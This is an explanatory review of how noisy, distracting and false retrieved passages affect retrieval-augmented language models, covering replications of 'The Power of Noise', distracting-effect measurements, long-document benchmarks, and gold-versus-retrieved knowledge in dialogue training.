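# How Noisy Retrieval Affects Language Models That Answer from Retrieved Text, and Whether Training Teaches Them to Recognise Correct Evidence

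## What a retrieval-based generator is and what can be wrong with its passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model and a document search. A search component, called the retriever, selects a few passages from a large collection of documents. The language model, called the generator, then writes an answer from the question and those passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They distinguished the knowledge in the generator's parameters, which training fixes, from the knowledge in the document index, which people can inspect, correct or replace without retraining the generator, which is useful when the documents change often.

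Search often returns bad passages along with good ones. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark that surrounds one relevant document with look-alikes, says the retrieved set "is rarely clean". To benefit from retrieval without repeating the retriever's mistakes, a generator has to use some passages and ignore others. Researchers have therefore measured how irrelevant, incomplete and false passages affect answers, and have asked whether training can teach a generator to tell good evidence from bad.

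### From the question to the answer

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", which serves here as a running example. The Millennium Falcon is a spaceship in the *Star Wars* films, and the expected answer is Lando Calrissian. The question comes from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries for which annotators found answers in Wikipedia.

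Some of the work happens before anyone asks anything. Cuconasu and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, cut it into passages of 100 words and ended up with about 21 million of them. A neural network, the encoder, turned each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever computes the dot product of the question vector with each passage vector:

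s(q, d) = **q** · **d**

The retriever scores each passage by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It sends the *k* passages with the highest scores to the generator.

Retrievers of this kind are called "dense", and their advantage is that they can match meaning even when the wording differs. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it, but a keyword method such as BM25, the usual alternative, would have difficulty finding that passage. But neither method checks whether a passage answers the question. A passage about the Falcon and Han Solo scores well because of its topic, whether or not it names an earlier owner.

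A program then joins an instruction, the passages and the question into one prompt. The generator writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token depends on everything before it. Cuconasu and colleagues instructed their models to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to write "NO-RES" if none contained it. In their printed example, the prompt held a single passage containing the right name, but the model wrongly answered "Han Solo". Experiments need to score the retriever and the generator separately because the generator can fail even when the retriever succeeds.

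Retrievers are usually scored by top-*k* accuracy, the fraction of questions for which at least one of the *k* retrieved passages contains the answer. Contriever, the encoder that Cuconasu and colleagues used, reached 0.25 with one passage and 0.61 with ten. BM25 reached 0.30 and 0.67. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a passage counts if it contains the answer string, even if it doesn't support the answer.

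Retrieving more passages raises the chance that at least one is useful, but it also brings in more that are not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Magic Mushroom*, a benchmark of retrieval noise, that the share of passages with real evidence falls steadily as the retriever returns more of them. Top-*k* accuracy counts a set of ten passages as a success even if only one is useful and the other nine are noise.

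### Kinds of passage

The table gives an example of each kind of passage for the Falcon question. The gold, distracting and random examples paraphrase passages that Cuconasu and colleagues print. The false and insufficient ones are invented.

| Kind | Example | What the generator gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Han Solo won the Falcon from Lando Calrissian in a card game. | The answer |
| Distracting | Solo and Chewbacca lost the Falcon to thieves and later reclaimed it. | The right topic, no answer |
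| Random | Critics praised the novelist Richard Yates, but his books sold poorly. | Nothing |
| False | Han Solo won the Falcon from Jabba the Hutt in a card game. | A wrong answer in the form of a right one |
| Insufficient | Han Solo won the Falcon from the man who later ran Cloud City. | Part of the evidence |

Annotators do not label every passage that deserves to be called "gold". The 21 million passages probably include others that name Calrissian. Cuconasu and colleagues call such passages "relevant" and reserve "gold" for the one that the dataset's annotators chose.

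Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the whole set of passages. The Cloud City passage alone is not enough to answer the question, but it becomes sufficient once a second passage says that Calrissian ran Cloud City. *Sufficient Context* (2024) therefore tests whether the documents together are enough to infer the answer. A generator might also fill the gap with information about *Star Wars* learned in training, and then readers could not tell from the answer alone that the evidence was incomplete.

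Distracting passages have a second name, hard negatives, which comes from the training of retrievers. Karpukhin and colleagues trained theirs partly on passages that shared most of the question's words but lacked the answer, so that it would learn to rank them lower. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, point out that a hard negative is hard for the retriever, whereas a distracting passage misleads the generator, and they measure the misleading directly. They show a model one irrelevant passage, tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer, and compute

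DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage).

A value near 1 means the model almost always answers when it should decline. Some of those answers may come from the model's memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question.

They also divide distracting passages by what makes them tempting. Some are on a related topic, such as a passage that gives the birth date of Lincoln's son when the question is "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" Others describe a hypothetical or different situation in which the answer would be different, mention a wrong answer only to deny it, or suggest a wrong answer with a hedge such as "may have". The last two kinds are close to false passages, since they contain the wrong answer and only a word or two stops them from asserting it.

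Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking distracted models more than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting. Their explanation is that an irrelevant passage good enough to mislead the retriever can mislead the generator too. A better retriever therefore returns fewer irrelevant passages, but those it does return are more harmful.

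Papers use different terms for the same kinds of passage. *Magic Mushroom* calls passages with false facts "distracting noise" and harmless on-topic passages "inconsequential". *NOVA* (2026) calls false passages "counterfactual" and those that merely share the topic "relevant noise". A claim that distracting passages ruin answers can therefore mean different things in different papers.

### Two abilities, and a formula for the ideal

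Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, distinguish two things a good generator should do. It should use helpful passages to answer correctly, and when the passages do not help, it should ignore them and fall back on the knowledge stored in its parameters. Lewis and colleagues had already observed this fallback. Their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, whereas a system that can only copy text from passages would have scored zero.

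Shen and colleagues write the ideal as a formula. Let *q* be the question, *c* the retrieved context, *a* a possible answer and *a\** the correct one. Then

p_robust(a | q, c) = δ(a − a\*)  if a\* ∈ c,
p_robust(a | q, c) = p(a | q)  otherwise.

The symbol δ denotes a distribution that puts all the probability on the correct answer. So if the context contains "Lando Calrissian", the ideal generator answers "Lando Calrissian" with certainty. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as it would with no context.

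This target is clean but leaves out a good deal. Only someone who already knows the answer can check the condition "a\* ∈ c". This hardly matters for the thieves passage, because a careful reader can see that it names no previous owner. It matters a lot for the Jabba passage, which is false but has the same form as the gold passage and contains nothing that shows it is false. The formula treats it like any other unhelpful passage, to be ignored, and does not explain how the generator would find out that it should ignore it.

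The formula also has no place for abstention, or declining to answer. If the generator hasn't learned who owned the Falcon, p(a | q) is spread over guesses, and the ideal generator guesses. Shen and colleagues leave out abstention on purpose. They argue that a model that declines whenever retrieval fails can never do better than its retriever and wastes its own knowledge. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, instead favour abstaining when the passages are irrelevant. If a model is given the passage on Richard Yates and answers "Lando Calrissian" from memory, it has done well by Shen and colleagues' standard but not by Adlakha and colleagues'. The first standard seems right for a trivia game, but it is hard to defend for a tool that is supposed to report what a company's contracts contain.

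The formula also leaves out partial evidence, though this is a smaller omission. It allows an answer from the context or from memory, but not from both, so the Cloud City passage would be discarded along with the one about the novelist.

Discernment means having both abilities, using a passage when it is good evidence and setting it aside when it is not. A test that uses only gold passages cannot detect discernment. A generator that copied whatever name it found in the passage would get a perfect score on such a test, because it would answer "Lando Calrissian" from the gold passage, but it would also answer "Jabba the Hutt" from the false one.

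### Gold-only and mixed training

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of one task. Here, each example has an input, made up of a question and its passages, and a target answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable given the input.

In gold-only training, every example comes with a gold passage that contains the answer. Copying from the passage always works, and the model is never penalised for relying on a bad one. In use, the retriever supplies the passages. With Contriever and a single passage, three in four questions would come with a passage that lacks the answer, which never happens in gold-only training. Shen and colleagues describe gold-only training as a common setup and warn that it can lead models to rely on the context even when it is distracting.

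SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia paragraph. Karpukhin and colleagues cite a drop in the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, from above 80% to below 40%, when a system had to find the paragraph itself. Some of the drop comes from the retriever failing to find the paragraph, and some comes from the questions, which annotators wrote while looking at the paragraph and which often make little sense without it. The mismatch in training therefore cannot account for all of the drop.

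The technique does not require training only on gold passages. Lewis and colleagues trained their generator on whatever the retriever returned, five or ten passages per question, without telling it which were good. Mixed training lies between these two practices. Some examples come with gold passages and others with noise, in proportions the experimenter chooses, but the target is always the correct answer. When the target is "Lando Calrissian" and the passage is about Richard Yates, the model cannot produce the answer by copying from the passage.

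A model trained on such examples may learn to check whether the passage answers the question, or it may learn to rely less on every passage, good or bad. The two would look much alike on a test with only noisy passages. The difference should appear on gold passages, where a model that merely relies less on its context would lose accuracy. An experiment on mixed training therefore needs to test models on both noisy and gold passages.

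### Scoring the answers

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to an accepted reference answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) ignores punctuation and articles in this comparison. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, balancing the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Recall is the second share alone, so extra words in the answer don't lower it.

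Adlakha and colleagues show that exact match, F1 and recall can give the same answer very different scores. To the question "Where are One Direction from?" the reference answer is "London, England". The reply "One Direction are from London, England" is correct, but it scores 0 on exact match, 0.5 on F1 and 1 on recall. They also had people judge 1,200 answers from four models. Of the 961 answers that the judges accepted, 78% failed exact match. Recall can be too lenient, since "Lando Calrissian or possibly Jabba the Hutt" would get full marks if either name were the reference answer.

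Exact match works tolerably for comparing two models that the same fine-tuning has taught to answer in two or three words, but it misleads when one of them is a chat model that answers in sentences. Cuconasu and colleagues accept any reply that contains a reference answer, but this still counts "Roosevelt" as wrong when the reference is "President Roosevelt". In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated Cuconasu and colleagues' experiments and traced a substantial part of the errors to truncated or malformed answers, which a 15-token limit makes more likely.

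### An invented example

Suppose the retriever finds a gold passage for a fraction *h* of the questions. A generator's overall accuracy is then

accuracy = h × (accuracy with gold) + (1 − h) × (accuracy with noise).

A hypothetical model A, after gold-only training, answers questions with an accuracy of 0.90 when given a gold passage and 0.20 when given noise. A hypothetical model B, after mixed training, scores 0.88 and 0.32. A does slightly better on the usual gold-passage test. But with a retriever that succeeds on 60% of questions, A reaches 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62, and B reaches 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.656.

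A scores 0.02 higher than B on each question where the retriever succeeds, and B scores 0.12 higher than A on each question where it fails. They break even where 0.02 × h = 0.12 × (1 − h), at h ≈ 0.86, and A wins only above that. Real retrievers often fall short of it. At Contriever's 0.25 with a single passage, B would score 0.46 to A's 0.375. The retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions reached 0.854, almost the break-even point, but it needed 100 passages per question.

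At that point the formula is too simple, because it assumes that accuracy with gold stays at 0.90 no matter how many other passages are retrieved. A generator that has to pick one useful passage out of 100 may do much worse. The formula also assumes that accuracy with noise is fixed for a given model, but results from Amiraz and colleagues suggest that this accuracy falls as retrievers improve and their mistakes become more plausible.

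## Random and distracting passages given to models without special training

A language model may find the answer when the prompt contains only the gold passage, but miss it when other passages are added. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. They gave each model the gold passage plus other passages that were either all distracting or all random. They tested four small open models without special training for the task: Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, with about 7 billion parameters each, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion.

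They also varied the position of the gold passage in the prompt, which always ended with the question. The gold passage came directly before the question in the "near" arrangement, among the other passages in "mid", and before all the other passages in "far".

In *The Power of Noise*, distracting passages lowered accuracy in almost every case, but random passages sometimes raised it, which surprised the researchers. The paper recommended retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones. If the effect isn't real, developers who follow this advice would be adding irrelevant text to their prompts for no benefit.

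### The results under the original set-up

Mazuryk and colleagues reran the experiments in 2026 with Llama 2 and MPT, and got nearly the same figures for Llama 2. With the gold passage alone, Llama 2 answered 56.5% of the questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy in the replication, in per cent, when other passages were added.

| Passages added | Distracting, gold far | Distracting, gold mid | Distracting, gold near | Random, gold far | Random, gold mid | Random, gold near |
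|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | – | 42.8 | 46.9 | – | 48.8 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 28.4 | 37.8 | 30.8 | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| 14 | 25.9 | 23.1 | 41.4 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 58.7 |
| 18 | 23.6 | 18.0 | 37.9 | 34.7 | 29.9 | 56.2 |

When the gold passage is near the question, adding one distracting passage lowers accuracy by almost 14 points, and adding 17 more lowers it by only about five more. A single random passage lowers accuracy by almost 8 points. Accuracy then rises as more random passages are added, but it is significantly above the gold-only score only with 12, 14 or 16 of them. The largest gain, with 14, is only 2.2 points.

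Random passages did not consistently help the other models in the original experiment. MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages near the question. Phi-2 gained less than two points with one or two passages and lost accuracy with four. Falcon's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 37.0% with eight.

The position of the gold passage mattered a great deal for Llama 2 once the prompt was full. With 18 distracting passages, the model scored 37.9% when the gold passage was near the question and less than half that when it was in the middle. But the ranking of the three positions (near the question, in the middle and far from it) varied with the other passages in the prompt. With one distracting passage, the model did slightly better when the gold passage came first, and with four to ten random ones, it did better when the gold passage was in the middle than when it was far from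 the question.

Distracting passages from a different retriever were also harmful. Cuconasu and colleagues took some from ADORE, a retriever trained specifically on hard negatives. One such passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7%, slightly below its accuracy with one from Contriever.

The most quoted figure, an improvement of "up to 35%", comes from a different test, in which the prompt held whatever the retriever returned, with no guarantee of a gold passage. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved passages and 25.3% when 15 random passages were added, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or 35% in relative terms. Adding random Reddit posts instead raised accuracy to 27.9%, and adding strings of random words raised it to 26.3%. Random words contain no information about any question, so the benefit had to come from something other than the content of the added text.

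Cuconasu and colleagues suspected that attention might explain the effect of random passages. Attention sets how much weight a language model gives to earlier parts of its input as it produces each token, and earlier research had linked degenerate output to very concentrated attention. The team measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when the weights are more evenly spread, and found that it roughly tripled when random passages accompanied the gold passage. They reported this pattern but did not establish its cause.

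### Why the benefit disappeared

Mazuryk and colleagues examined the models' outputs to find the cause. The original experiments cut every answer off after 15 tokens and let the models refuse by answering "NO-RES", even though the gold passage was always present in the tests that added other passages to it. They also used plain-text prompts without a chat template, the set of markers that mark where the user's message ends and a chat model's reply should begin.

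These choices produced failures that had little to do with how well the models read the passages. A model asked where the surname Mora comes from was given a gold passage that began "Mora is a Spanish surname", but it started to explain which document held the answer and ran out of tokens while copying the document's title. A model asked whom the Yellow Rose of Texas is named after wrote "Emily Morgan" and then "NO-RES". The gold passage gives that name as an alias of Emily D. West, but the scoring accepted only "Emily D. West".

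The clearest case is Llama 3, a newer model that Mazuryk and colleagues added. Under the original prompt, it scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages, a far larger apparent benefit than any in the 2024 paper. But 73.6% of its gold-only outputs contained placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", as if the prompt were a form with a blank to fill in. Of these outputs, 98.5% were wrong, and they made up about 85% of the model's errors with the gold passage alone. Adding random passages stopped the model from writing placeholders, for reasons that remain unclear, but this is not evidence that they helped it read the gold passage.

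Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 did not have this problem and did best with the gold passage alone, even under the original prompt. Adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by 3.5, 2.6 and 7.3 points respectively.

Mazuryk and colleagues then corrected the set-up one step at a time, always placing the gold passage near the question. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. Accuracy is in per cent, and the models run at full numerical precision instead of the compressed 4-bit form used originally.

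| Set-up | Llama 2, gold alone | Llama 2, 14 random added | Llama 3, gold alone | Llama 3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Refusal option and request for short answers removed | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

The chat template stopped Llama 3 from writing placeholders but made Llama 2 do much worse, because it now opened its replies with phrases like "Here is the answer" and reached the output limit before giving one. Raising the limit solved most of that. Even then, random passages seemed to help Llama 2 by 14 points, more than in the original paper, because it still often wrote "NO-RES" when it had only the gold passage. This result could have been reported as strong confirmation of the effect. After the refusal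 option was also removed, both models did best with the gold passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by about two points.

The other three models behaved similarly with the repaired prompt, losing 0.2 to 2.6 points. A second wording, which let the models say they were unsure, lowered gold-only accuracy for all five. Under that wording, Qwen 2.5 again gained about two points from 14 random passages, so the refusal option is probably part of the explanation.

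In their replication, Mazuryk and colleagues write that the effect persists at full precision and conclude that compression did not cause it. Their figures support this for MPT, whose score rose from 17.5% to 28.1% with six random passages, but not for Llama 2. Llama 2's score barely changes in the table above, and it fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with 14 random passages in a separate full-precision run. Compression may well have contributed to Llama 2's small original gain.

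The absolute scores under the better prompt may also be somewhat too high, because the scoring accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, and a 100-token reply can include a whole sentence copied from the gold passage. This matters less when comparing prompts with and without random passages. A more serious limitation is that Mazuryk and colleagues reran only the test with random passages and the gold passage near the question with the better prompt. They did not rerun the tests with distracting passages or other gold-passage positions, or the test that produced the 35% figure.

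### How distracting is a passage?

The old prompt could also have caused part of the harm attributed to distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues provide a better test because their models scored between 78.5% and 84.1% with the gold passage alone, so formatting could have caused far fewer failures.

The distracting-effect score is the probability that a model will not decline to answer a question when given one irrelevant passage. It can be computed without generating an answer. The researchers first discarded any passage that contained the reference answer or that a separate model judged to imply it. They then scored passages with seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from four datasets.

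Some of the passages came from retrieval and some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote examples of several kinds of distracting passage. Amiraz and colleagues also tried to retrieve passages that were close to the question but far from its answer, by subtracting the vector of the answer from the vector of the question:

E(q, a) = E(q) − λE(a),

where λ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer. This clever idea produced less distracting passages than ordinary retrieval did. The most reliable source was the top irrelevant result of a retriever with a reranker, although for about 48% of questions some other method found a worse passage. Among the written passages, those that hedged a wrong answer were the most distracting on average, and those that merely discussed a related topic were the least. A plausible wrong candidate seems to do more damage than a shared subject.

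Amiraz and colleagues checked whether the seven models agree on which passages are more distracting by computing Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and ignore the size of the scores. The correlations were very high, so the researchers argue that the distracting effect is an intrinsic property of a passage and depends little on the model.

That claim goes further than the evidence, because models can rank passages similarly and still differ widely in how much any one passage misleads them. One of the paper's examples asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the distracting passage describes a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage scored 1.00 for the 3-billion-parameter Falcon and Qwen models and 0.97 for the Llama model of that size, but 0.31 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama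 and 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter one, which almost always declined to answer from it.

Amiraz and colleagues next paired the gold passage with an irrelevant one. They called the irrelevant passage "hard" if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and "weak" if it was below 0.2. They tried both orders and averaged the results, so that position would not favour either passage. On Natural Questions, a weak passage lowered scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Falcon model wrongly answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even though it was given the gold passage and the distracting passage explicitly stated that this was a mistaken belief.

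The accuracy of the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, still fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard passage. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost only slightly more. Size may still offer some protection, since a larger model may encounter fewer passages that score above 0.8. But a passage that can fool the model when alone can still do so when the right answer is next to it. Amiraz and colleagues later used such passages as training material.

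The losses are smaller than the 14 points Llama 2 lost to a single distracting passage, even though Amiraz and colleagues deliberately picked bad passages. Better models and a better prompt could both explain the difference, and no experiment here separates their effects.

### Real search results

The results so far compare noisy retrieval with a prompt that contains only the gold passage. A developer deciding whether to use retrieval at all needs to compare it with a prompt that contains no passages. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses 1,891 questions from five datasets and supplies between 5 and 100 real search results, without deliberately adding noise.

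Let f(q, k, o) be the score on question q with k passages in order o, and f(q, 0) the score with no passages. Cao and colleagues compute three measures:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0), so that retrieval did not make the answer worse.
- Size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer with k passages is at least as good as with every smaller number tested.
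- Order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across three orders of the same passages: the retriever's own, the reverse, and a reranked one.

Every model scored above 75% on all of them. Cao and colleagues call this surprisingly good and contrast it with earlier studies, which found that models handled artificial noise poorly.

A question that the model gets wrong without passages can never count as a degradation. If a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and retrieval spoils a quarter of those, its no-degradation rate is therefore still 90%. The order robustness score, by contrast, drops sharply when a single answer changes. If an answer is right in two orders and wrong in the third, σ is 0.47 and the score for that question is only about 0.06. An average of 75% on short-answer questions would therefore mean that whether the answer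 is right depends on the order in about 27% of cases. Position still evidently matters much less here than it did for Llama 2 in a full prompt.

Cao and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy the models lose by not being fully robust. For each question, they kept the model's best answer across all passage orders and all numbers of passages up to the current one. This raised accuracy by 8 points for GPT-5 and by 15 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. These are upper estimates, because picking the best of many attempts also counts lucky guesses. Robustness was much lower on customer-support questions that require long answers, partly because long answers vary a lot anyway. The form of the prompt again affected results, with Claude models doing better when the passages arrived as the result of a search-tool call than as part of the user's message.

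*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) shows how much an average can hide. It separates questions that a model already answers correctly without passages from those that it does not. On the known questions, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 51.2 points with noisy retrieval and 41.6 points even with ideal retrieval. Known questions made up only 18.5% of the total, and on the rest the model gained 8.0 points with noisy retrieval, so the net change was

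0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points.

The known questions start at 100% by construction, so their score could only go down, and some of the loss probably reflects correct answers that the model could not reliably repeat. Exact match may add to the loss by rejecting correct answers that are worded differently. But these effects would have to be very large to explain a loss of 41.6 points, and the ideal passages were supposed to help.

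### Longer inputs and newer models

The random passages in the 2024 experiments were 100 words long. *RENDER* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models on longer text, the history of a user's conversations with a chatbot. A typical question is "Where do I live now?", asked by a user who first mentioned living in Boston and later moved to Denver. The model received either the raw conversation or short notes such as "User lives in Denver (moved from Boston)".

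On 200 questions, nine random distractors lowered average accuracy from 44.9% to 36.1% with raw conversations, but only from 43.4% to 41.9% with notes. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.5% to 33.0% with raw conversations and gained slightly with notes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost the same amount with either form, 5.0 and 5.5 points. Random material can clearly hurt recent models, at least when there is a lot of it to read. However, the comparison favours the notes, because Si and colleagues built them from parts of the conversation already known to contain the evidence. A real memory system would have to find those parts itself.

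*MUDDLE* tries to separate the effects of length and topic, which are easy to confuse in such tests. It has 270 questions about long PDF documents. The model reads the document that contains the answer, either alone or with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each. The added documents are either on the same topic or taken from the sets that accompany other questions, which keeps the two groups similar in length and origin. The position of the document with the answer varies between questions but is the same for every model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, as judged by another language model.

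| Model | Right document alone | With 4 on the same topic | With 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 |

Documents on the same topic lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points, while random ones lowered it by 1.5. The difference is statistically significant when the tests with two and four documents are combined (p = 0.016). Same-topic documents also lowered Grok's score more than random ones did, but the gap was smaller, and Gemini's score hardly changed. These differences are small and come from a single run per condition, and the prompts with four same-topic documents were about 6% longer than those with random ones.

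The instruction also told the models to reply "Not answerable" if the documents did not contain the answer, and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong. The replication of *The Power of Noise* found that a refusal option can lower accuracy even when the evidence is present, so some of the lost points may come from models refusing to answer despite having the right document, rather than being misled by the others.

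## Dialogue systems trained on knowledge chosen by people and tested on retrieved knowledge

The experiments so far used models that were not specially trained for the task. A mismatch between training and real use appeared early in knowledge-grounded dialogue, where a system looks up text and uses it to reply in a conversation. Datasets for this task often record which text a person relied on for each reply, so developers can train on this "gold" knowledge for nearly every turn. Once the system is talking to users, no such label exists, and it must rely on the text it retrieves.

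### How a reply gets its gold sentence

For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers chat in pairs about topics such as Gouda cheese, podcasts and bowling. One played a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". Before each of the wizard's turns, a keyword search over Wikipedia used the topic and the last two messages to find about 61 candidate sentences. The wizard clicked the one most relevant to the reply they wanted to make, then wrote the reply. When one apprentice mentioned working as a lifeguard, the wizard picked a sentence saying that in some areas "the lifeguard service also carries out mountain rescues" and replied with a remark about those rescues. Wizards replied without using a sentence in only 6.2% of turns. The dataset contains 22,311 conversations.

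The wizard could already have a reply in mind when choosing a sentence, but a dialogue system has to choose from the conversation alone. Several sentences may lead to a good reply, but only the wizard's choice counts as correct. On topics that also appeared in training, Dinan and colleagues' best selector picked the same sentence as the wizard 25.5% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random choice.

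"Wizard of Wikipedia" tested its reply generators with the gold sentence and with one the system selected, and scored the replies by F1 against what the human wizard wrote. The end-to-end model, which selects a sentence and writes the reply within one network, scored 35.5 with gold sentences but only 16.9 with its own selections. A model with no knowledge scored 17.8. A two-stage system with a separately trained selector did worse than the end-to-end model with gold sentences (30.7) but better with selected ones (18.6). A developer who compared the two only on gold sentences would therefore have picked the one that does worse when the system has to select the sentence. Some of the reversal comes from the two-stage system's better selector, so the comparison doesn't show how well each generator copes with the same bad sentence.

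Dinan and colleagues also tried an early remedy, "knowledge dropout", which hides the knowledge from the generator for part of its training. It raised the two-stage system's F1 from 18.6 to 18.9 with selected sentences and barely changed it with gold ones. It did not raise F1 on unfamiliar topics. Knowledge dropout trains the generator to reply without the knowledge sentence, but not to tell a good sentence from a bad one.

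### Gold sentences and retrieved passages

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, applied retrieval-augmented generation to the same dataset. Their system searched all of Wikipedia instead of choosing among the wizard's candidates. They computed ordinary F1 as well as Knowledge F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the knowledge sentence the wizard chose. The table shows results for BART-Large, a model with 400 million parameters, on familiar topics.

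| Knowledge supplied | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 17.7 |
| Five retrieved passages | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| Gold sentence | 39.1 | 61.2 |
| (The wizard's own reply) | 100 | 35.9 |

Retrieval helps, but it closes only a small part of the gap to performance with the gold knowledge chosen by people. A mismatch between training and use cannot explain this, because the retrieval version was trained on retrieved passages. Some of the gap comes from the retriever's failures. The rest comes from an advantage no retriever could provide, since the gold sentence reveals what the person was about to say.

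The wizards were told not to parrot their sentences, and their replies scored 35.9 on Knowledge F1 (last row). The model that received gold sentences scored 61.2, so it stuck to the sentence much more closely than the wizards did, as one would expect after training only on gold sentences. On a second dataset, of conversations about films, people's replies overlapped little with the gold paragraph (5.2), and supplying it barely changed F1, which was 15.8 without it and 15.5 with it.

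Word overlap does not show whether a reply is true, so Shuster and colleagues had researchers in their lab judge replies on unfamiliar topics. The judges found false information in 68.2% of BART's replies without retrieval. For example, BART wrote that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With five retrieved passages, the rate fell to between 7.9% and 21.0%, depending on how the system combined them.

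Hallucination rates were higher when the models were given more passages. FiD-RAG, which encodes each passage separately and then reads them all together while writing, had a rate of 7.9% with five passages and 19.8% with 25. For RAG-Token, which can draw on a different passage for each word, the rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%. The judges rated about 100 replies, so the first increase is probably real, but the second could be chance.

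On familiar topics, FiD-RAG's ordinary F1 hardly changed between five and 25 passages (22.9 and 22.3), but its Knowledge F1 fell from 27.7 to 21.2. With 100 passages, its Knowledge F1 was 15.9, lower than BART's score with no passages. RAG-Sequence, a third version that considers a whole reply for each passage separately, kept its Knowledge F1 at about 28 with five to 50 passages. Noise seems to have done the most damage when the generator could mix material from several passages in one reply.

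### A selector that does better in training than in use

Training a system on its own selections would seem to remove the mismatch, because nobody hands it gold sentences. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Knowledge from Large Pre-Trained Models for Unsupervised Knowledge-Grounded Conversation*, found that the mismatch can survive anyway. They worked with PLATO-KAG, a system that learns to select knowledge without gold labels. Its selector gives each candidate sentence *z* a score f(h, z) for the conversation so far, *h*, and keeps the best *K*. The generator then computes the probability of a reply *r* as a weighted average over those sentences:

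P(r | h) = Σ P(z | h) · P(r | h, z).

Training raises the probability of the human reply, so it also trains the selector to find sentences that make that reply likely. The wizard's sentence was among the top *K* in 90.3% of cases on the training conversations, but in only 68.1% on the test conversations. The generator therefore had to reply without it more than three times as often in the test as in training. The selector had probably overfitted to the training conversations, which gave the generator less training in handling selection mistakes.

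The remedy was to make the selector worse during training. Li and colleagues added a random number to each score before choosing the top *K*:

f(h, z) + G, with G = −log(−log U),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. G follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property. After the noise, each candidate comes first with a probability proportional to exp(f). If two sentences score 2 and 1, the weaker one wins 27% of the time, but if they score 5 and 1, it wins less than 2% of the time. The generator therefore mostly practises on near misses, which resemble the mistakes a real selector makes, and seldom on sentences that are obviously wrong.

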